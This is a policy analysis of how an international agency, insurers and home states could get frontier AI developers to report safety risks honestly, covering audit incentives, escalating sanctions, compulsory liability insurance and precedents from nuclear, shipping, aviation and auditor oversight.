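Auditing every report from one developer raises its expected penalty for a false report from $150 million to $600 million, three times the gain. But this uses three of the agency's six audits. The other seven developers file 21 reports, so p for them falls to one in seven and their expected penalty to about $86 million. Unless the agency has spare auditors, concentrating audits on one developer gives the others more reason to lie.

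The agency should announce in advance how a developer can earn lighter treatment, for example by producing the missing logs and passing four audits in a row. A developer that expects strict treatment whatever it does has little reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest a short, severe punishment that ends sooner if the firm helps to carry it out. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers to investigate misconduct and publish the results. An AI developer could similarly pay outsiders to search its earlier reports for other omissions, so the agency would need to do fewer audits.

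### What studies of escalation have found

Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) cautions that not every form of escalation applies Ayres and Braithwaite's theory. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because researchers have often tested only part of the theory.

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from the enforcement of American air pollution rules. The EPA designates plants with serious or repeated violations as high-priority violators and fines them more heavily. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used plant records to model when companies invest in pollution controls. They estimated that, with the same total fines, pollution damage would have been 164% higher if fines had not depended on a plant's history. The estimate comes from a simulation based on real behaviour, not an experiment, and it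 tests escalating penalties rather than starting with persuasion.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) examined persuasion more directly by comparing successive inspections of about 400 Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved where inspectors expressed disapproval but treated managers with respect, and worsened where inspectors stigmatised managers. The researchers did not assign inspectors at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

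Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to study enforcement by the country's competition authority. They found little evidence that the authority was practising tit for tat, so their study is a weak test of whether it works. It does suggest that a policy of escalation may look quite different to the companies subject to it than to the regulator.

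Braithwaite lists a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues on his website as evidence for responsive regulation. The review pooled earlier studies of corporate crime. Single measures, such as tougher laws or punishment alone, had mixed results, but combinations of measures significantly reduced offending. This supports using both inspection and persuasion, but doesn't show that a regulator should use them in a particular order.

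### How far the EU has climbed

The Commission has so far followed the lower part of the pyramid fairly closely. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them did not begin until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers, describes supervision before that date as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

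The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, a clear example of escalation after non-cooperation. Even these requests, the mildest formal step, must warn of the fines for a misleading answer.

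In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers say (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In October it was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests, and the requests did not in themselves establish a breach (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). By early December it did not appear to have announced an evaluation, a corrective order or a fine under these powers.

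The Act lets the Commission skip steps. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so without waiting for an inadequate answer when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's independent scientific panel.

American law has fewer steps for escalating sanctions. In what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, firms write their own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them. California's SB 53 is similar, but developers can adopt safety frameworks without approval. The law also doesn't let the state block a release, so small fines are the harshest sanction available under it.

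In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a much stronger sanction. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not published the text or settled how much power the government would have. If the final law offered few options between a request and a block, officials would face the same difficulty as the regulator that can only take a television station off the air.

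### Eight firms that the agency knows well

In the survey of 96 Australian regulators, those that oversaw few companies in a single industry were more cooperative, as were those whose inspectors visited the same companies regularly and those with many inspectors who had worked in the industry. An AI agency would probably meet all these conditions. With eight developers to oversee, it could learn who signs off test results at each one, recognize excuses it has heard before, and judge whether a missed deadline is unusual.

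This kind of knowledge can be valuable. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But random audits are harder to predict, and an AI agency that relied only on its own judgement to choose whom to inspect could miss a developer with a good reputation and a well-hidden problem.

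Having few firms also makes the harshest sanction, exclusion, less credible. Suppose exclusion would cost a developer $10 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that governments would impose it, because hospitals and ministries use its models. The threat adds $100 million to the expected cost of being caught. Blocking one unreleased model might cost the developer $400 million, but if the agency would do so half the time, that threat adds $200 million. This block is easier to impose because no customer depends on the model yet. Governments could also make exclusion more credible by requiring important public services to be able to switch to another developer.

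An important company can still face lesser sanctions. According to etailment, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, while Google's services remained available.

Each decision would also set a precedent that every other developer could study. Ayres and Braithwaite think one well-publicised case can warn a whole industry, but a lenient decision would influence other developers just as quickly. If the agency halved one developer's fine and the other seven expected the same treatment, the expected penalty for a false report would fall from $150 million to $75 million for all of them. The first developer to face a heavy sanction would therefore have an unusually strong reason to fight it in court, and its rivals might want it to win.

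Bluffing would be difficult for the same reason. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that when fines were trivial, British water pollution inspectors kept their authority partly by making prosecution sound worse than it was. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this bluff would work for long in a more litigious country such as the United States. Eight AI developers with large legal departments would probably discover the agency's real limits quickly.

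### Capture and the role of outside groups

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that encourage cooperation, such as long relationships and discretion, also encourage capture. An inspector who has worked with the same safety team for five years may accept a weak explanation to preserve the relationship, or because a job at the developer would pay three times as much. Responsive regulation makes this hard to detect, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a lenient decision was a reward for fixing a problem or a favour to the developer.

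The usual protections have drawbacks. If the agency rotated inspectors, it would lose much of what they had learned about each company, and strict rules would prevent it from responding to a developer's behavior. An agency that oversaw several industries would have less expertise in each.

Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose tripartism, which makes a public interest group the third party in regulation. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations and can go to court itself if the regulator does nothing. The Midas Project had none of these rights when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, so it had to argue from public documents. The EU's AI Office has a complaint tool, but filing a complaint doesn't give an outsider a place in the negotiations.

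Giving outside groups full access to reports would be dangerous where a report describes how to misuse a model. The agency could admit a few representatives with security clearance, but the public would have to trust them, and developers could try to win them over too. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the role, so that a group that became too friendly with the industry could be replaced. The agency could also publish every move up or down the enforcement pyramid, with its reasons but without technical details.

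An international agency without police or courts could escalate by enlisting outside groups. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes networked escalation for poor countries that struggle to discipline powerful corporations. The regulator enlists more partners at each step instead of relying only on heavier state sanctions. The agency could similarly inform national regulators first, then large customers, and finally the cloud companies that supply the developer's computing power. These partners would need to act on the agency's findings even when doing so cost them business.

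### Breaches that should start higher up

Escalating sanctions slowly can lead to large losses when the danger is severe. Suppose a concealed fault gives a model already on sale a 1% chance each month of causing a $10 billion disaster. An agency that spends six months on queries and correction orders accepts a risk of almost 6%, or an expected loss of about $585 million. Baldwin and Black argue in *Really responsive regulation* (2008) that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may need to go straight to the upper levels of sanctions.

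Starting with persuasion also makes the first lie more profitable. If the agency answered a first false report with only a query and a correction order, the developer would expect to gain the full $200 million from it instead of $50 million. Permanent strict supervision would then have to cost the developer more than $400 million a year, instead of $100 million, to deter it from lying.

The agency's first response should therefore depend on the breach. It can start with a query for a late form or an honest mistake, but it should start with a fine and a restricted release for altered logs or a concealed escape, even if the developer has never lied before. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail against a firm that cares only about profit and expects to deal with the regulator just once, and that a state can feasibly punish the most serious offences automatically.

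The agency often won't know at first whether it is dealing with a mistake or a lie. It could hold back a release for two weeks while it investigates, without accusing anyone or imposing a fine. The hold might cost the developer $20 million and, if the fault is real, avoid a 0.5% chance of the $10 billion disaster. It would then be worthwhile if the fault were more than 40% likely to be real. For a $100 billion disaster, a likelihood of more than 4% would be enough.

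## Compulsory liability insurance and the underwriter's questions

An agency that holds back a release while it investigates has to estimate how likely a fault is. Insurers routinely make such estimates, and they lose money when they believe a client who understates its risk. Under compulsory insurance, a developer could release a model only if it had a liability policy, which pays people whom the model harms. An underwriter, who decides whether an insurer accepts a risk and at what price, would question the developer before anything had gone wrong. But a developer could get a lower premium by making its model look safer than it was, so the insurer, like the agency, would have to tell true answers from false ones.

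### From application to claim

In 1766 the English judge Lord Mansfield ruled in *Carter v Boehm* that a buyer of insurance must disclose what it knows about the risk, because the insurer has to rely on the buyer's account. Today disclosure usually starts with a questionnaire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions for companies that build or use AI agents. An underwriter would ask how far a system acts without human approval, who is responsible for its risks and what powers that person has. The underwriter would also request test logs, incident logs and the procedure for reporting near misses. Several of the paper's authors work for insurers, which would gain from a larger market, but the list covers much of what a safety report would contain.

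Policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, and sometimes deliberately. Trout and colleagues therefore want underwriters to test systems under ordinary conditions, to see how often they fail, and under attack, to see how badly. They would repeat the tests regularly and charge less to companies that allow deeper access. The results help to set the premium, which is roughly

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin).

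Exposure measures how much the company uses AI. The adjustments reflect its safeguards, its industry and the risk that many policyholders will suffer losses at once.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that changed its models every few weeks would have to keep its insurer informed or risk losing its cover.

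After a claim, the insurer can compare the application with the developer's records. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the policyholders' lawyer David Halbreich discusses how answers about governance can become warranties, promises whose breach an insurer uses to deny a claim. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium if the applicant misled it deliberately or recklessly. If the error was less serious and the insurer would only have charged more had it known the truth, it pays a reduced share of the claim.

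### When lying to the insurer pays

Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and has a 3% chance each year of causing a loss that uses all of it. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $30 million. If the developer claims the risk is 1%, it pays $10 million and saves $20 million.

Let s be the chance that the insurer discovers the lie after a claim, in which case it recovers the whole $1 billion from the developer. Lying then costs the developer an average of 0.03 × s × $1 billion, and honesty pays when

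$30 million × s > $20 million,

that is, when s is above two thirds. The agency in the running example exposes only one false report in eight, but an insurer facing a $1 billion bill can afford to examine one developer's logs much more closely than an agency can examine 24 reports.

If the true risk is q and the developer claims a lower one, q′, the developer is better off being honest when s > 1 − q′/q. Suppose the true risk is 3%. A developer that would claim 2% is better off being honest once s exceeds one third, but one that would claim 0.1% is better off being honest only if s exceeds about 97%. The threshold is higher for the bigger lie because the repayment is the same for both. A developer that decides to lie therefore gains most by claiming the lowest risk that the underwriter would find plausible.

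Lying is harder to deter under real policies, because insurers add a profit margin. With a margin of 20%, the premiums become $12.5 million and $37.5 million, so the lie saves $25 million and s must exceed 83% to deter it. The insurer also can't recover more than the developer has left after the disaster. If that is less than about $667 million, lying pays even when the insurer is certain to find out.

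The reduced payment for mistakes can't deter lies either. A developer that paid a third of the correct premium would receive a third of its claim and lose $667 million. At a 3% risk, that loss averages $20 million, exactly what the developer saved on the premium. This is fair to a developer that made a mistake, but a liar might also escape discovery. The insurer must therefore be able to prove that the developer lied, which is difficult if its managers sincerely underestimated the danger.

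### Victims who depend on the policy

If an insurer could void the policy of a developer that lied, the victims might go unpaid. Compulsory schemes therefore limit the grounds on which insurers can refuse to pay. In Britain, a motor insurer generally must compensate people injured by a driver who lied on the application, and can then try to recover the money from the driver.

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention takes a similar approach to oil tankers. A tanker's owner is liable for pollution damage even if the owner was not careless, with a few exceptions, such as war. Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct, but not because the owner lied on the insurance application. Member states must make sure that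 tankers using their ports are insured, wherever they are registered.

Nuclear conventions make the plant's operator liable even when it is not at fault and require it to have financial cover. If the cover falls short of the operator's liability limit, the state where the plant is located must make up the difference. The table gives the main limits, some of them in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40.

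| Scheme | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention, 1992 | Tanker owner or its insurer | 89.77 million SDR (about $125 million) for the largest ships |
| International oil pollution funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | Total compensation of 203 million SDR (about $285 million), or 750 million SDR (about $1.05 billion) in states that joined the supplementary fund |
| Vienna Convention on nuclear damage, as amended in 1997 | Plant operator, with a possible state contribution | At least 300 million SDR (about $420 million) |
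| Paris Convention on nuclear liability, as amended in 2004 | Plant operator | At least €700 million |
| Price-Anderson Act, United States | Insurers, then all reactor operators together | About $500 million, then about $13 billion |

Trout and colleagues give the American figures and add that the government forms a third tier. All these limits are small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated that the Fukushima disaster will cost more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

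Under similar rules for AI, the insurer in the example would pay the victims $1 billion and then try to recover the money from the developer. Since a bankrupt developer couldn't repay it, the insurer would have a strong reason to find the lie before selling the policy. An insurer that can void policies has less reason to check, because it can collect premiums for years and look for false answers only when someone claims. Restricting insurers' defences could therefore improve their questioning as well as protect victims, though it would also raise premiums and lead some insurers to refuse cover.

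### What ship inspectors miss

Most ocean-going ships get liability cover from P&I clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they insure. The clubs send surveyors to inspect older ships and can require repairs or refuse cover. They also rely on classification societies, which set technical standards for hulls and machinery and certify that ships meet them. Shipowners choose and pay the classification societies, so the societies have the conflict of interest described earlier for auditors.

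The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. It had a valid certificate from the Italian classification society RINA, to which it had switched from another society only the year before. French courts convicted RINA of negligently causing pollution, and the country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. That year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank off Galicia in 2002. Spain also fought the ship's insurer for years over a claim of up to $1 billion.

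An AI agency could require insurers and testers to pass their records to the new firm when a developer switches, so that the developer couldn't hide a bad finding by switching. The agency would also have to check that each insurer could pay claims. Norway's financial regulator found that Ro Marine, whose certificates turned up on tankers carrying Russian oil, had been selling ship insurance without a licence.

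### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have spent much of this period trying to limit AI risks they had taken on by accident. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither promises to cover AI losses nor excludes them (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found that insurers explicitly covered some losses, excluded others and left the rest silent.

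AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported. Standard exclusions became available in January 2026. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option of using it, so the number doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would recommend that clients go elsewhere.

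Specialist AI policies have low coverage limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million across several providers, with yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale does not exist.

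The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead (summarised in The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said it might be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

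Little is public about what underwriters ask these developers. In general, they now request bias tests, evaluation results, records of human oversight and model cards, which summarise how a model performs. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology. But a small policy can't pay for a thorough audit. With a 3% annual risk and a $50 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $1.5 million a year in claims, less than a third of the $5 million cost of one audit in the running example.

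### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. An insurer has to estimate the likely harm and decide which precautions are worth having, and unlike a government inspector, it loses money if it gets these judgments wrong. It can then charge careless clients more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them or refuse to insure them.

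Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). If an insurer spends $5 million teaching a developer to reduce its risk, a competitor can offer the safer developer a cheaper policy the next year. Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer, for example by encouraging clients to complete checklists or hide information that would help someone sue them. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because clients have less reason to be careful when somebody else will pay for the damage.

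The evidence is mixed on whether insurance makes companies more careful. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied underground fuel tanks in the United States, where some state funds had paid to clean up leaks without charging riskier owners more. They estimated that replacing such a fund with private insurance reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%. But Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs of moral hazard among Chinese companies with pollution insurance.

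*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers owned by their clients, and those that specialise in one industry, usually prevent losses better than others. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. It also has no competitor for some of the cover that plants must buy, so a rival can't profit from its safety work. Trout works for an AI insurer but says that it did not fund the research.

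A specialised insurer could learn a great deal about each frontier AI developer because there are so few. But it may have no past catastrophic accidents to show which developers are careless, whereas fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which owners are.

### When the loss could be a catastrophe

A developer with a 3% yearly risk of disaster has about a 74% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer with a 1% risk has about a 90% chance. An insurer would therefore learn little from ten years without a disaster about whether it had insured the safer or the riskier developer, and the models would have changed completely by then.

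The insurer would have to rely on tests and on models of how accidents might happen. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they have thought of them, as with nuclear accidents, but that they failed to foresee terrorism on the scale of 11 September 2001. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that without independent evaluation of AI models, underwriters end up pricing their own uncertainty. Insurance therefore can't replace good auditors. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't set a price until governments decide who is liable for what.

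One fault can also cause many losses at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. A managing director at Aon said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of related claims caused by one AI provider's error. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model, for now, from policies sold to businesses that use AI. That would protect the insurers, but their underwriters would then have no reason to ask about the faults that most concern a safety agency.

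Even an insurer that knows the risk exactly has too little reason to require safeguards if the damage could exceed the policy's limit. Suppose the disaster in the example would do $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard would cut its yearly probability from 3% to 1%. The safeguard would save society an average of $2 billion a year, but it would save an insurer with a $1 billion limit only $20 million a year. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard if it cost more than $20 million a year. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. That limit would raise the insurer's saving to $400 million a year.

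In theory, charging a developer in advance for all the expected damage would get round its limited ability to pay, but Guerreiro and colleagues point out that the regulator would first have to learn what the developer believed. The government could sell cover above the commercial limit at a price based on risk, though it would need answers to the same questions as the underwriter and have less reason to press for them. Cheap state cover could make matters worse. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

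Sharing losses among developers would keep more of the cost within the industry. If eight developers agreed to split everything above $1 billion equally, a $9 billion disaster would cost each of them an extra $1 billion. Each would then have a reason, as American reactor operators do, to expose a reckless competitor. Trout prefers a specialised insurer, ideally one that developers own together. But he warns that where courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with its industry, a single insurer might resist higher safety standards because they would increase its members' liability. Developers would also have to let rivals, or staff whom rivals help to choose, examine their secrets.

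Without such an arrangement, insurers might compete by asking fewer questions. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reported in June that falling prices were making insurers reluctant to exclude AI, since customers could go elsewhere. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), predicts that insurers will pool their money for catastrophic risks, which would end this competition. But a badly written law could preserve it. Trout's example is a rule requiring only $100 million of cover, allowing many exclusions and accepting almost any insurer. The largest companies could satisfy it through captives, which are insurance subsidiaries they own, so the underwriter's questions would come from the developer's own staff. He would require much more cover, limit the insurance requirement to catastrophic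 risks and exclude captives with a single owner.

### What an agency could learn from a premium

A premium of $30 million for $1 billion of cover suggests that the insurer puts the risk at no more than about 3%. The estimate is rough because the price also includes profit and a charge for uncertainty. Trout thinks insurers that agreed to cover catastrophic AI risk might demand more than 10% of the limit, or over $100 million, even if they had found nothing wrong. Differences between developers' premiums would be more informative. If one insurer charged seven developers $30 million and the eighth $90 million for the same cover, the agency would have good reason to audit the eighth.

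Refusals could also be informative, but an insurer may refuse because it already has too much AI risk. A developer also needs only one insurer to accept it, so if three refuse and a fourth agrees, the agency will see only the most optimistic insurer's price unless it also learns of the refusals. Nuclear conventions offer a partial precedent for reporting refusals, since they require an insurer to give the public authorities at least two months' notice before it cancels a plant's cover.

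Insurers normally keep applications confidential, and developers would want this to continue because the applications contain trade secrets. A treaty could require member states to override that confidentiality, but developers would then answer the underwriter differently. If admitting a 3% risk could also cost a developer its $200 million release, lying would be worth $220 million, while the insurer's right to recover its payment costs a liar at most $30 million on average. Even if the admission led only to heavier auditing that cost the developer $30 million a year, lying would be worth $50 million, still more than the insurer could expect to recover. Both the insurer and the agency would get less reliable information. As with scored forecasts, the agency could safely use premiums only for small decisions, such as one extra audit. Publishing only industry totals would not hide much, because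 with eight developers anyone could guess which one had raised the average.

Similar fears could reduce reporting inside companies. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported internally under the September accord to deny cover to a company's directors. He meant this to strengthen the accord, but it also gives directors a reason to prefer that nobody writes the problem down.

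An insurer wants to know about every failure before it sells a policy, but afterward it may have to pay if victims learn what happened, so both it and the developer benefit from secrecy. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. An agency that wanted to learn from underwriters would therefore need a law requiring them to report serious incidents and suspected lies, with penalties for insurers that didn't.

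## When a home state protects its own developers

A treaty binds states, not companies. An international agency would therefore depend on a developer's home state, the state where the developer has its headquarters, to admit inspectors and collect fines. Suppose the home state in the running example lets a penalty through only half the time. The expected penalty for a false report falls from $150 million to

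0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $1.2 billion = $75 million,

and the fine needed to deter the lie doubles to $3.2 billion.

Protection also makes audits less worthwhile. In the audit game described earlier, an agency that chose freely when to audit would audit one report in three, and one report in ten would be false. If exposing a lie prevents harm only when the home state acts, and the state acts half the time, each audit prevents half as much harm on average. In equilibrium, one report in five would then be false, and the agency would have to audit two in three.

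A developer can also try to make its government more protective. Once the agency has exposed its false report, the developer expects to pay $600 million. If it persuaded officials to again halve the chance of a penalty, it would expect to save $300 million, so it could afford a great deal of lobbying.

### Motives and means

Tax revenue is probably a minor motive for protecting a developer. At the US federal rate of 21%, the treasury would collect $42 million from a $200 million gain. A government would care more about a $1.2 billion fine leaving the country. A treaty could let the home state keep the fine, but the state might still not want to weaken a company it relied on.

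Military advantage is a stronger motive. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this may see a delayed release as a national loss and fear that inspectors will pass secrets to a rival. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that concerns about access, verification, security and relative advantage make any US-China talks on AI safety fragile.

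The home state has several ways to protect a developer:

- **Classification.** It can declare test results secret, so that the developer would commit a crime by sharing them.
- **Blocking laws.** It can forbid companies to obey foreign demands. France has restricted the transfer of business documents for foreign legal proceedings since 1968. A US government advisory says that six Chinese decrees issued in 2026 increase Beijing's power to punish companies for obeying US law, as HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) reports.
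- **Delay.** It can insist on reviewing every document before the developer hands it over. If the developer values a dollar due next year at 80 cents, three years of delay cut the cost of a penalty almost in half.
- **Weak national penalties.** It can honour the treaty on paper while fining developers no more than California's $1 million.
- **Retaliation.** It can punish the agency's officials or member states. The United States has imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In December 2025 it also threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms.

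### China's auditors and the American delisting law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. China cited sovereignty and state secrets in refusing to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in mainland China or examine, from Hong Kong, their work on Chinese companies. A Chinese securities law that took effect in 2020 also barred foreign regulators from directly collecting evidence in China. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had apparently invented about $310 million of sales.

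Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to ban trading in the company's shares. China's refusal now threatened companies such as Alibaba, which gave them a reason to want a settlement. By August 2022, more than 150 companies were on the commission's list.

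That month China agreed that the PCAOB could choose which audits to inspect, see the complete working papers, and interview staff. More than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the PCAOB announced it had obtained full access. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined, though the PCAOB said such results were not unusual in first inspections.

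The law achieved in less than two years what earlier negotiations had not. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have prevented inspectors from seeing some of the most sensitive records. A home state could similarly tell a developer to stop selling its most sensitive models abroad.

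### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran reduced the IAEA's access in stages. In 2021 it stopped applying its additional protocol. In 2022 it removed 27 surveillance cameras after the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised it, and in 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day.

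Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites prevented the visit, according to Libnanews (2026). Israel began the attacks that day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and in September Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions.

This pressure had not restored access by November 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but Libnanews reports that other essential sites remained closed to them and that the IAEA didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. The agency's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to up to 60% was 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA can't say how much of this uranium remains or where it is, however carefully it designs its samples. Its director general, Rafael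 Grossi, has proposed a step-by-step return, but the published extracts of his report give no timetable that Iran has accepted.

An AI agency could face both problems seen in this case. Iran responded to criticism by cutting access further, so a sanction can leave inspectors knowing less. And refusing access doesn't prove that a state has diverted anything, so governments that would rather not act have a defensible reason to wait.

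### Aviation audits of governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether governments properly license and inspect their own airlines. These audits have been compulsory since 1999. In 2006 national aviation directors agreed that ICAO would publish the results and name any state that had not consented by March 2008. If a government fails to deal with an immediate danger, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

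In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had certified airlines without adequate checks. This was neglect rather than deliberate protection, but it also let unsafe operators keep flying. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a warning in June. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

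ICAO relies on other governments to act on its findings because it can't ground an airline itself. An AI agency could similarly audit whether each home state collects safety reports, punishes false ones and admits inspectors, and leave the response to other countries.

The method failed with Russia. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia registered leased aircraft that were still on other countries' registers, and ICAO published a concern in June. Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, which kept flying at home and to friendly countries.

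### When pressure on a state works

Let H be the value to a home state of protecting a developer, X the cost that other states could impose in response, and y the chance that they do so. The state protects the developer when

H > y × X.

If protection is worth $2 billion and other states could impose a $10 billion cost, a 10% chance of a response won't change the government's mind, but a 25% chance will. Thailand gained little from lax checks and stood to lose valuable routes. China had more at stake, but the American law made a response almost automatic. Iran and Russia were already under heavy sanctions, so other states had less left to threaten them with.

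The United States is a harder case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so H is large, and many of the countries that might respond depend on these companies' models. In the dispute over auditors, the United States could press China because Chinese companies badly wanted to keep their access to the American market. An AI agency might have to put the same pressure on the United States without a market of comparable size.

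### The United States, China and the EU in late 2026

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Apart from state laws, outside scrutiny of American developers depends largely on voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord. Congress may change this, because the Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the changes they describe would give foreign inspectors access to developers' records.

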